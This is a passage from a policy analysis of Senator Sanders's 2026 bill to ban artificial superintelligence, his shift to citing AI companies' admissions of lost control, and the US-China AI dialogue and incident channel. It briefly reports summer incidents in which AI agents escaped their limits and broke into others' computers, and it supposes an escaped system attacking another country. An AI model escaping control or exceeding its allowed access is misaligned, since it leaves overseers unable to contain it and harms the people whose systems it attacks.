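The bill did not get through Congress. Cappelletti wrote in September that it was unlikely to pass under Republican control. On 2 December, Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) still described what the bill *would* do, while Sanders urged Congress to act. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

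### From a probability to an admission

In May Sanders had justified his demands by the size of a risk, but by September his argument had changed. When he announced the bill, he wrote on X that if the leaders of the major AI companies "acknowledge that they are losing control", it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* supports this argument by citing the summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped their limits, and the companies' promises to stop.

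He kept to this even when a suitable number was available. In the second week of September, Hubinger published an estimate of over 10%, which almost exactly matched the figure in Sanders's May argument. But Common Dreams reported that Sanders responded to that week's warnings by writing that AI's own builders "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". The next day he called a loss of control "a very real possibility".

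The new argument has two advantages. It doesn't require anyone to trust a forecast, so it avoids Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that such forecasts are too unreliable to guide policy. People also tend to believe a statement that harms the speaker's interests, and a company has little to gain from admitting that its product broke into someone else's computers.

But Sanders overstated the admissions. In April his office had said that the people building AI "admit they may not be able to control it". By September he was saying that AI leaders acknowledged they were already losing control. The companies had reported losing control of particular models on particular occasions, which is serious but is not an admission that they can no longer control the technology.

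If American companies cannot control their own systems, as their admissions suggest, the natural remedy is for the American government to regulate them, which would not require China's cooperation. Sanders's older 10% argument supported international coordination because the danger it described would reach every country, wherever it started. He still needs that premise to argue from the companies' admissions to a treaty.

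William Lawrence, the Democratic nominee for a House seat in Michigan, made a similar argument using half the probability and disasters less severe than extinction. He said in a September video that "even a 5% chance" of a released bioweapon, entrenched authoritarian rule or an AI hacker bringing down the economy would be too great. He proposed that the federal government pause AI development and data center construction.

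### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, at a summit that produced few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). They agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, which China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) notes that the leaders signed nothing. The May summit therefore produced only a plan for the first form of cooperation.

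The talks, the first on AI under the Trump administration, took place in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Trump seemed to want nothing more from them. At the United Nations that week he attacked a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and on the morning of 24 September he wrote on the subject, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", adding that this was China's position too, as Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported.

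A day later the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology, with another round by November, and a channel through which each country could contact the other about AI incidents. It called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump had begun to use "super intelligence" as his name for all AI, so the name doesn't show that the governments were answering Sanders's third demand. The Chinese government's version of the agreement, which ChinaTechNews quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

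The incident channel is the most concrete thing the U.S. and China agreed on all year. If an AI system escaped in one country and began attacking computers in the other, a quick explanation could stop officials from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). For now the channel counts as talks, but an agreed definition of a reportable incident would be the two governments' first shared standard, though a small one.

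Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. That precedent is encouraging in one way, since the superpowers signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests within two months of agreeing on the hotline in June 1963. But the treaty between Reagan and Gorbachev that Sanders often cites came 24 years later.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control. But Trump also said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails" and adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence without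 going into what it means. It also reports that the US had tightened export limits on advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

Guardrails would become shared standards if someone wrote them down. Until then, the word "guardrails" does not commit either government to anything, and companies in either country cannot tell from it what to do differently.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is close to a shared standard, though the evidence for it is Bessent's spoken account. It also has little to do with Sanders's main worry, because both armies could follow the rule while companies in both countries built a superintelligence that nobody could control.

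By December, the governments had achieved the first of the four forms of cooperation and made a few gestures toward the second. They had not agreed to pause anything, and a treaty was no closer than in May.

The timing of the first agreement, about two weeks after Sanders's panel, doesn't show that he influenced it. His statement of 11 May welcomed the news that the two countries were planning to discuss AI, so the plan already existed. American and Chinese officials had also held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent, who worked on the incident channel before the September summit, had publicly criticized Sanders for inviting the Chinese scientists. Sanders may have made talks with Beijing easier to defend at home, but the summer's incidents gave both governments a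 more direct reason to want a way to warn each other.
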